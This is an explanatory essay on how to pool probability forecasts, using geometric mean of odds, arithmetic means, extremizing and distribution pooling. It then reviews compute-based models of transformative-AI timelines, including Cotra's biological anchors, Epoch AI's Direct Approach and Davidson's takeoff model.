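Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who sees new evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event is going to happen divided by its probability if not. Multiplying odds means adding log odds, so averaging log odds in effect averages the evidence behind the forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, pool forecasts of 0.1% and 50%. Averaging the log odds gives 3%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25%. If both forecasters are well calibrated, the one who said 0.1% must have strong evidence and the one who said 50% has none, so 3% seems more sensible.

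Averaging log odds is also externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling forecasts and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then pooling. Suppose two forecasters start at odds of 1:1000 and 1:10 and see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. Their odds become 1:100 and 1:1, which pool to 1:10. Pooling first gives 1:100, which also updates to 1:10. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 25.5% and pooling first gives 32.5%.

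In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) studied people who start from the same probabilities and then each learn different facts. For example, Ann, Ben and Carla are each dealt one of three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the King wins. Ann and Ben look at their own cards, and each says that Carla has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the King, so Carla is certain to win, but any average of their two estimates is still 50%.

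The logarithmic pool does find the answer when given the full forecasts. Ann and Ben each give themselves 0% and the other two players 50% each. The pool gives 0% to anyone either of them has ruled out, so Carla gets 100%. A linear pool gives her 50%. Baccelli and Stewart proved that, under their assumptions, logarithmic pooling is the only rule that matches what a person with everyone's facts would conclude.

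The geometric mean of odds is also linked to the log score. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, start from how much better a forecaster who gives probability p scores if the event happens than if it does not. Under the log score, this gap is ln p − ln(1 − p), which is the log odds. Under the Brier score, it is proportional to 2p − 1, so it is linear in p. The pooled forecast whose gap equals the average of the forecasters' gaps is therefore the geometric mean of odds under the log score and the arithmetic mean of probabilities under the Brier score.

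When the averaging method matches the scoring rule, the combined forecast has the largest guaranteed advantage over following a forecaster picked at random. For example, two forecasters might give probabilities of 10% and 50%. If the penalty is the negative of the log score, following one of them at random gives an average penalty of 1.498 when the event happens and 0.399 when it does not. The geometric mean of their odds gives a forecast of 25%, which lowers the penalty by about 0.11 in either case. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean of 30% lowers the average penalty by 0.04 in either case.

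Even so, anyone judged by the Brier score need not use the arithmetic mean, because a rule with a weaker guarantee can do better on average. But choosing a score and choosing a pooling rule both involve judging how much differences between small probabilities matter. The log score and the geometric mean of odds treat 0.01% and 1% as very different forecasts, while the Brier score and the arithmetic mean treat them as nearly the same.

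### When only one forecaster can be right

The arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability. If exactly one of several theories is true,

P(event) = P(theory 1) × P(event given theory 1) + P(theory 2) × P(event given theory 2) + …

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is correct when one expert has a good model, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which expert is which.

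External Bayesianity is undesirable here, because new evidence should also change how much each expert is trusted. Suppose the evidence in the earlier example was certain to appear if the event was going to happen and had a 10% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 1:10 had given this evidence an 18% chance, and the forecaster at 1:1000 had given it 10%. The forecaster at 1:10 predicted it better, so that forecaster now deserves 64% of the weight. With the new weights, the arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts is 32.5%, the same as if the forecasts had been pooled before updating.

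The post's other main argument concerns mutually exclusive events. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds one event at a time gives each event 32.5%, for a total of about 97% instead of 100%. A reader suggested rescaling the chances to sum to 100%, which gives each event a third. But, as the post's author replied, the pooled chance of A then depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

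The problem can be much larger for rare risks. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% from AI and 0.1% from pandemics, and another gives the reverse. Both put the total at 10.1%. Taking the geometric mean of odds gives about 1% for each cause, for a total of 2.1%. A logarithmic pool of all three outcomes (AI, pandemic, survival) raises the total only to 2.2%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% for each cause and keeps the total at 10.1%.

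The right total depends on what the two forecasters know. If each has strong evidence that one of the causes is harmless, their evidence combines like Ann's and Ben's, and the risk is lower than either of them thinks. If they only hold rival theories about which technology is dangerous, the risk is 10.1%.

### The two-coin argument

The same distinction was at issue in the debate over Froolow's headline figure of 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds of the synthetic forecasts. A critic imagined flipping a fair coin to choose which of two biased coins to flip next. If the fair coin lands heads, the next coin has a 99% chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a 1% chance. The overall chance of heads on the second flip is 50%, but the critic calculated that the geometric mean gives 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails.

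But 9.9% is the geometric mean of the probabilities, √(0.99 × 0.01), and Froolow had used odds. The odds are 99:1 and 1:99, so their geometric mean is 1:1, which is the correct 50%. Froolow reworded the essay to make the method clear, and the critic accepted that this answered part of the objection.

The rest of the argument still holds, because the 50% depends on the example's symmetry. If the biased coins have a 1% and a 49% chance of heads, the law of total probability gives 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone who relied on the 9% would turn down favourable bets.

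Froolow's results show the same conflict. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the synthetic worlds. If 7.6% is the chance that we live in such a world, these worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, already more than 1.6%. On this reading, the overall risk must be the arithmetic mean, 9.65%.

Froolow replied that there was a reasonable case for either mean, and that the spread of the results mattered more than any one summary. The best defence of 1.6% is that it pools opinions rather than averaging over worlds, but the synthetic forecasts are not anyone's opinions. By Froolow's account, almost every respondent also thought the risk was higher than 1.6%. Further calculations from the survey that Froolow supplied in the discussion show how much the result depends on what one pools and at what stage.

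| Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|
| Pool each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Pool each step by arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Create synthetic forecasts, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The 18.7% is the product of Froolow's six published averages, and it is far above the simulation's arithmetic mean of 9.65% because those averages are geometric means of odds. Using the arithmetic mean for each step gives a product that matches the simulation's mean, so nothing else in the spreadsheet was lowering the risk. The geometric mean of odds is higher than the arithmetic mean when most answers are close to 100%, as they were for some of Froolow's steps, and lower when most are close to zero, as the products are. Whether forecasts are pooled this way before or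 after the multiplication therefore changes the answer by a factor of eight.

### Pooling experts, then averaging over worlds

The critic proposed using both means in turn. The forecaster first pools the experts' estimates of each input by taking the geometric mean of their odds, then builds a distribution around each pooled value to represent the forecaster's own remaining uncertainty. The forecaster runs the model on those distributions and takes the arithmetic mean of the resulting probabilities as the final estimate. This method treats the experts as sources of evidence and applies the law of total probability only to possibilities that the forecaster cannot tell apart.

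The weakness of this method is that the result depends on how wide a distribution the forecaster puts around the pooled estimate. Suppose three experts give odds of 1:1000, 1:100 and 1:10, which have a geometric mean of 1:100. A forecaster who is certain of that value would forecast 1%. One who thinks the experts' errors are independent and partly cancel might use a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude on the log odds, which gives a mean of 2.2%. One who adopts the experts' full spread, about 0.8 orders of magnitude, gets 3.9%. That is higher than the 3.4% from simply averaging the three probabilities, so taking the geometric mean first has made no practical difference.

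A pooled probability that suits one question may be wrong for another. Suppose two experts put the yearly chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and each is equally likely to be right. The chance that it fails in the first year is 5.05%, the arithmetic mean. Its expected lifespan is 10 years under the first figure and 1,000 years under the second, which average 505 years. But a constant 5.05% chance of failure a year would give an expected lifespan of only about 20 years. It is safer to calculate the quantity of interest from each expert's figure and then average the results.

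### Zeros and outliers

A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that most writers regard this as a major defect, but in their setting a forecaster who says zero is reporting a fact, as Ann does in the card game. A survey respondent who types 0% usually means "very unlikely". Froolow changed such answers to 1%, and answers of 100% to 99%, but the choice of replacement matters. If nine forecasters say 10% and one says zero, replacing the zero with 1% gives a pooled forecast of 8.0%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 3.4%.

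Low but nonzero answers can also have a large effect. When Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the survey answers, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

High outliers distort the arithmetic mean instead. In the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets a bargain. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, and the median is 1 in 100 million.

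Another reader described a case with the same numbers in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate someone's chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can distinguish this case from the lottery.

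The median is a reasonable choice when careless answers are likely and nobody can identify them. Forecasters can also drop the extremes before pooling. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, removed the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts for each part of a nuclear-risk estimate, then pooled the other five geometrically. But trimming can also discard an extreme forecast from someone who researched the question, so it helps to ask for reasons before dropping any forecast.

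### Extremizing and the starting point

All the averages so far lie between the lowest and highest forecast, but the card game shows that the right answer may lie outside that range. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that if every forecaster says 60% on the basis of different information, someone who knew all of it could be more confident than 60%. If ten forecasters start at 50% and each reaches 60% through independent evidence, the combined odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58:1, or a probability of 98%. If all ten reach 60% by reading the same report, the combined probability is still 60%. The extremizing power d would be 10 for the independent evidence and 1 for the shared report, and real groups fall somewhere in between.

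The formula o^d assumes that everyone started at 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much this matters with two experts who have independent evidence and both say 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence in favour, and it is 50%. A more general formula therefore extremizes away from a baseline b, the odds before anyone saw evidence:

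log(extremized odds) = log b + d × (average log odds − log b)

Nobody knows what baseline to use when extremizing forecasts of AI catastrophe, so a forecaster cannot be sure that extremizing will move the estimate in the right direction. For example, if the pooled odds are 1:100 and the power is 1.5, the extremized odds are 1:1000 with a baseline of 1:1 but 1:10 with a baseline of 1:10,000.

### Tests on resolved questions

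Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared ways of pooling forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their method takes the geometric mean of the odds and extremizes it by raising it to a power. This beat several widely used rules. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median. The best power was somewhere between 1.2 and 3.9, which they estimated from events whose outcomes they already knew.

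Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence and then averaged the log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions. Much of the improvement may have come from the correction rather than the switch to log odds.

The forecasting website Metaculus has provided a larger test. The table shows results for 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower scores are better in both columns.

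| Rule | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (d = 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized (d = 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| The same forecast of 36% for every question | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The geometric mean of odds beats the arithmetic mean by 0.022 on the log penalty, so it typically gave about 2% more probability (in relative terms) to what happened. The gap shrinks to 0.005 when both rules use their best extremizing power, chosen in hindsight. The geometric mean of odds is usually more extreme than the arithmetic mean, and the Metaculus community used to be underconfident, so any rule that sharpened its forecasts would have helped. The community has been much better calibrated since 2020. In a rolling test that set the power from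 the previous 100 questions, extremizing made almost no difference over the most recent 200 or so questions.

In the analysis, giving recent forecasts more weight mattered more than the choice of averaging method. It improved the log penalty of the geometric mean of odds by 0.040, nearly twice the geometric mean's advantage over the arithmetic mean.

These tests provide little evidence about forecasts that differ by factors of a thousand. The Metaculus analysis covered only probabilities between 1% and 99%. An older experiment, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, found no clear difference between the two means, but its probabilities ranged only from 5% to 95%. Even if each of the 69 geopolitical events had a true probability of 0.1%, there would have been a 93% chance that none happened. Researchers would need several hundred questions with similar disagreements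 to find out whether 1% or 3.4% is the better pooled forecast for experts like the three above. In 300 such questions, about three events would occur if 1% were right and about ten if 3.4% were right.

### Pooling whole distributions

For a quantity such as training compute, each forecaster gives a distribution, and there are again two main ways to combine the distributions. A linear pool averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each range of values. Percentile averaging takes the average of the forecasters' 5th percentiles, the average of their medians, and so on, usually on a logarithmic scale.

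Suppose two forecasters have lognormal distributions for the compute needed to automate some kind of work. One is centred on 10^26 FLOP and the other on 10^32 FLOP, and each has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

| | Linear pool | Percentile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shape on a logarithmic scale | Peaks at 10^26 and 10^32 | One peak at 10^29 |
| 90% interval (FLOP) | 10^24.7 to 10^33.3 | 10^27.4 to 10^30.6 |
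| Chance of being within a factor of ten of 10^29 | 2.3% | 68% |
| Chance that 10^27 FLOP is enough | 42% | 2.3% |
| Mean (FLOP) | 7 × 10^32 | 1.4 × 10^30 |

Percentile averaging puts most of the probability where both forecasters put almost none. It also gives almost no chance that a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2026, would be enough, although one forecaster thinks this is 84% likely.

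The linear pool keeps both opinions, but its median is misleading. The median is also 10^29, which falls between the two peaks, where there is little probability. It is very sensitive to the weights, and giving the lower forecaster 60% instead of 50% would move it to about 10^27. The two peaks and their weights are therefore a better summary.

A logarithmic pool of these two distributions gives the same result as percentile averaging, but only because their spreads are equal. If the forecaster at 10^32 had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, percentile averaging would still centre on 10^29, with a standard deviation of two orders. The logarithmic pool would centre on about 10^26.6, because it gives more weight to the more confident forecaster. That helps if the confidence is justified, but people's intervals are usually too narrow.

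The linear pool suits forecasters with rival theories, such as one who compares AI training with a human lifetime of learning and another who compares it with evolution. If one of the theories is roughly right, the truth is probably near one of the pooled distribution's peaks, and there is no reason to favour values between them. The same applies to a single forecaster who is undecided between two models.

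Percentile averaging suits forecasters who use the same theory and differ because of small errors in measurement or judgement. Their errors partly cancel, so the middle is the best guess. A linear pool would be too wide. Even when every forecaster is well calibrated, a linear pool of their differing forecasts tends to be underconfident.

However, small errors cannot plausibly explain a gap of six orders of magnitude. If both distributions were well calibrated and the errors independent, two forecasters would be that far apart only about once in 45,000 times. At least one of them must be badly overconfident or working from a mistaken theory, so anyone who averages their percentiles should also make the result much wider. When the centres are only one order of magnitude apart, the choice between the linear pool and percentile averaging hardly matters, since their standard deviations are 1.1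 and 1.0 orders of magnitude.

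## Models that derive timelines from training compute

In the early 2020s, many forecasts of AI timelines came from models that compare the effective compute needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) with the amount a company or government could afford in a given year. A transformative AI is one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra built the best known of these models at Open Philanthropy and described it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Later models borrowed much of it.

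The forecaster starts with a probability distribution over the requirement, then projects how much effective compute will be available. The forecast follows from comparing them year by year:

P(transformative AI by year t) = P(requirement ≤ effective compute available in year t)

Available effective compute is the product of the money spent on a training run, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Its growth rate in orders of magnitude per year is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

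### Turning orders of magnitude into years

If effective compute grows by a steady g orders of magnitude a year, then

years until the crossing = (exponent required − exponent available today) ÷ g

If g is 0.5, effective compute roughly triples every year, and a spread of two orders of magnitude in the requirement becomes a spread of four years. If g is 0.1, the same spread becomes 20 years.

Growth in effective compute will probably slow eventually, because spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy forever. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^27 effective FLOP, and a forecaster gives the compute requirement a lognormal distribution with a median of 10^31 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The table compares steady growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year with growth that drops to 0.1 after ten years.

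| Percentile | Requirement (effective FLOP) | Wait with steady growth (years) | Wait if growth slows after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10^28.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 50th | 10^31 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 75th | 10^32.3 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| 90th | 10^33.6 | 13.1 | 25.6 |

The slowdown leaves the median unchanged but nearly doubles the 90th percentile. A long tail of late dates in a published forecast may therefore come mostly from an assumed slowdown, and only partly from a belief that the compute requirement could be very large.

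Errors in the growth rate matter most when the required compute is far above current levels. A gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 20 years to close if compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and ten years if it grows by one. At the slower rate, the requirement would have to be 100,000 times smaller to shorten the wait by the same ten years.

### Six biological anchors

Since nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would take, Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She developed six hypotheses, or anchors, about how much it would take with 2020 algorithms.

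Two of the anchors count computation directly. The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by all animals with neurons since the first ones appeared. It multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time and by 10^4 FLOP per second per animal (about what a tiny worm's nervous system performs), which gives 10^41 FLOP.

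The other four anchors estimate the size of the model and then the cost of training it:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in a subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred her estimate on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and K and α are constants from research on how data needs grow with model size.

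Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback within a second, while one that learns to run a long project might wait years for it. She considered everything from one second to a billion seconds plausible, and divided this range into short, medium and long horizons, each spanning three orders of magnitude. H can vary across much of this range depending on modest assumptions. In one of her examples, each longer timescale gets a fixed fraction of the training data that remains after the shorter ones. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

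The genome anchor uses the same formula with long horizons, but sets P to the 750 million bytes in the human genome instead of about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Cotra doubted this anchor because a mouse has about as much DNA as a human. If the genome's size determined how much compute training takes, researchers could already have used little compute to train a mouse-sized model that learns new games quickly, and they had not.

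| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than all of these | not specified | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^27 because Cotra corrected for training runs that had already happened. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP and was not transformative. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below that level and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon distribution, and it hardly affected the others.

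Cotra set the weights by judgement. She first estimated an 80% chance that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would suffice, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor. She then gave the four hypotheses that require less compute than these a total of 65%, based on how plausible she found them, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. She could see how someone might put the 80% figure closer to one in three, in which case the median requirement would probably be above 10^38 FLOP.

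Combining the hypotheses by weight gives a linear pool, the usual choice for rival theories. Hypotheses that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor (the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days) have 35% of the weight in total, as do those that require more, including "more than all of these". The overall median therefore falls near the medium-horizon anchor's median, and the other anchors mostly affect the early and late tails. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the model, observes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the estimates, and this weighting explains why.

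### From the requirement to a median of 2052

According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, it projects that the price of computation will halve about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. It also projects that spending on the largest training run will rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Finally, it projects that algorithms will double in efficiency every two to three years, with a different limit for each anchor.

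These rates add up to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Once spending reaches its limit and can grow only as fast as the economy, the total drops to about 0.25. When prices stop falling as well, it drops to about 0.13. An extra order of magnitude in the requirement therefore adds two and a half years to the timeline at first, then four, then nearly eight. Even without a slowdown, crossing the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution medians would take more than 30 years.

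The model gives an 8% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She assumed that if the requirement exceeds all the anchors, nobody will build transformative AI this century, so the probability could not exceed 90%.

These dates estimate when somebody could afford the training run, which may be years before anyone does it. Cotra also thought the model was too optimistic about the near term, when other bottlenecks such as regulation might matter more, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI.

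Only the requirement had a probability distribution. The halving time for prices, the doubling times for spending and algorithms, and the limits on all three were point estimates, which users could change in a spreadsheet. The spread of dates in Cotra's best guess therefore reflects uncertainty about the requirement alone, though she also published conservative and aggressive versions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the projections.

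Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the model overconfident for this reason. When he reran it in 2022 with his own best guesses, the median moved from about 2052 to 2036. He weighted the anchors similarly, but the main differences were that he assumed a smaller AI model and algorithms that doubled in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years. The smaller AI model lowers most of the compute requirements by about three orders of magnitude, equivalent to seven or eight years of growth at the original rate. Most of the remaining shift therefore probably came from the faster algorithms. The original forecast had included no uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress, and its estimate of that rate later proved to be its most damaging error.

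### Criticism of the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that a future AI would use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to the AI's. An early forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec illustrates the problem. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on the human brain's operations per second, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that a model with so many adjustable inputs had produced a date 30 years away, as AI forecasts often do.

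Cotra's framework has a partial answer. If training one huge model would work, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply, by the time anybody can afford to train such a model. A better method would bring the date forward, so the calculation gives a rough upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the expensive method works at all, and he suspected that scaling up the language models of the time would soon stop improving them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has instead stayed fairly smooth and measurable, with no new paradigm of the kind he expected. That supports the framework's answer but does not prove that the method extends to transformative AI.

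Others accept the comparison with biology but dispute the numbers. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution. One critic argued that rerunning evolution would also mean simulating the environment, and that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. Another used the solar energy reaching Earth to set a limit of 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt adapted the second method, assuming that living things compute less efficiently than physics allows, and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They also complained that some bounds on the inputs were arbitrary and that some ranges covered many orders of magnitude.

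A disagreement of nearly 20 orders of magnitude about the evolution anchor has little effect on the median date, because the anchor has a weight of 10% and already lies mostly above the median requirement. Moving it to 10^60 would lower the 78% chance for 2100 by at most ten percentage points. Disputes about the weights, or about the size of a brain-like model, affect the forecast much more.

A more general complaint is that the combined distribution is too vague to be useful because it covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model could still rule out some views. He gave his own probabilities and the range outside which he would struggle to understand someone's reasoning.

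| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

The lower limits for 2060 and 2100 are the best supported. The model projects that by then developers could afford training runs large enough for even quite demanding anchors, and they would have had decades to solve other problems. Someone who still thinks transformative AI very unlikely has to explain what else would stop it. The upper limit of 50% for 2036 relies instead on compute still being scarce and on nobody finding a method that needs much less of it, so it depends on the growth rates, the part of the model that had been studied least.

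### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, estimates the required training compute without using biology. It is based on a hypothetical judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a human expert or an AI wrote it. The better the AI predicts what experts write, the more the judge has to read to decide. If the judge still cannot tell after reading about a scientific paper's length of text, the AI can in effect write scientific papers, which Epoch AI considers a transformative ability.

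The link to compute is a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and E is the part of that error that no model can remove. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The central values of the exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

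For each token it reads, an ideal judge gains an amount of evidence equal to the removable error, L − E. Developers therefore have to cut that error to a tenth to make the judge read ten times as much. If they split compute optimally between parameters and data, the removable error is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β), or about −0.15. A tenfold cut then takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Even doubling the amount the judge has to read takes about 90 times as much compute.

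This makes the model very sensitive to two lognormal inputs from polls within Epoch AI. The first is the number of tokens a human judge should have to read, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000. The second is how many times more tokens a human judge needs than an ideal one, with a median of 53.1 and a 15th to 85th percentile range of 9.84 to 290. If the two are independent, they alone give the requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude before any adjustment, equivalent to 14 years of growth at 0.5 orders of magnitude per year. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot an AI's writing.

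Epoch AI then adjusted the distribution twice. The first adjustment accounts for the failure of training runs of about 10^25 FLOP to produce transformative AI. The model assumes that the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year rises with the compute in use, then performs a Bayesian update on eight years without success at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. This update replaces Cotra's manual cutoff of low values. It makes low compute requirements less likely because they should have led to success already.

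The second adjustment reflects the view that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper way to automate research than imitating human text. Epoch AI moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP by multiplying its distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7:

new exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (old exponent − 25)

A requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. Lowering the requirements makes sense, but the figure of 5/7 does not come from any measurement. The adjustment also narrows the distribution by 29% on a logarithmic scale, even though believing that an estimate is too high is no reason to be more certain of the answer. Lowering every exponent by the same amount would have corrected the bias without reducing the spread.

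The table separates the measurements in the model from the judgements.

| Input | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Fit to language models trained on internet text | That it holds for scientific writing and at far larger scales |
| What the judge has to read | Average length of scientific papers | The interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the human judge's handicap |
| Adjustments to the requirement | No transformative AI at 10^25 FLOP | The form of the update, and the factor of 5/7 |
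| Algorithms | Gains in computer vision of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | How well that rate transfers to transformative AI, and where progress stops |
| Spending | Past growth in the cost of large training runs | A limit of 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output |
| Hardware | Trend in the speed of top chips | Future gains from specialised designs |

In 2023 the limit on spending for a single training run corresponded to between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion, a range of two orders of magnitude.

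In the model's Monte Carlo simulation, the 10th percentile for transformative AI is 2025, the median is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. The median is therefore four years after the 10th percentile but 55 years before the 90th. A slowdown would produce this long late tail, because draws with a high compute requirement reach the limits on spending and algorithms before they meet the requirement. In 9% of draws, transformative AI does not arrive by 2100.

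Until January 2024, the published charts left out that 9% and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. The same rescaling would raise the current 57% chance of arrival by 2030 to 63%. Readers who did not know this would have mistaken a forecast that assumes arrival this century for an unconditional one.

The model's documentation also gives inconsistent inputs. Its main text gives an 80% interval of 146% to 246% for yearly growth in spending, while the technical appendix uses a distribution that implies 34% to 91%. According to the change log, Epoch AI replaced the lower range in October 2023. The newer rate is about twice the older one in orders of magnitude per year, so anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix will get later dates.

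### Growth that depends on investment

The Direct Approach draws the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms independently. But a boom in AI would probably speed up all three, and a crash would slow them all down, so independent draws make these extremes too rare.

Tom Davidson dealt with this by modelling the causes of growth. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, he extended the biological anchors to estimate how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them. In the model, investment pays for research on chips and algorithms. As AI takes over more of that research, progress speeds up, and the growing value of AI attracts more investment. The growth rates therefore rise together, and the modeller doesn't have to choose a correlation for them.

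This changes how many years each order of magnitude takes. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 20% to 100% automation would require effective compute to grow by four orders of magnitude. That would take about ten years at the initial growth rate in the biological anchors report, but the median in his simulation was about three years because growth speeds up along the way.

Davidson gave wide distributions to the inputs, including the return on research spending, since past returns may not continue. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the main analysis used 10,000 samples of the inputs. A second analysis used lower compute requirements, and a third tested which inputs mattered most. A drawback of modelling the causes is that it captures only the correlations the modeller has thought of. Epoch AI expects models that simply extend past trends to give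 wider ranges than causal models, and perhaps to overstate the chance of very long timelines.

The median date for AGI in Davidson's simulation was 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the settings he chose. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox recalculated the date in 2025 using newer figures from Epoch AI and got 2030. Faster growth in effective compute, based on measurements, moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated, largely by judgement, that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP and by itself moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and scenarios with further adjustments averaged about 2030.

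*GATE* models the feedback across the whole economy. Investment in AI automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. The model calculates the investments that would give people the greatest long-run benefit from consumption, rather than extrapolating spending. It also assumes that rapid expansion is expensive, since chip factories take time to build.

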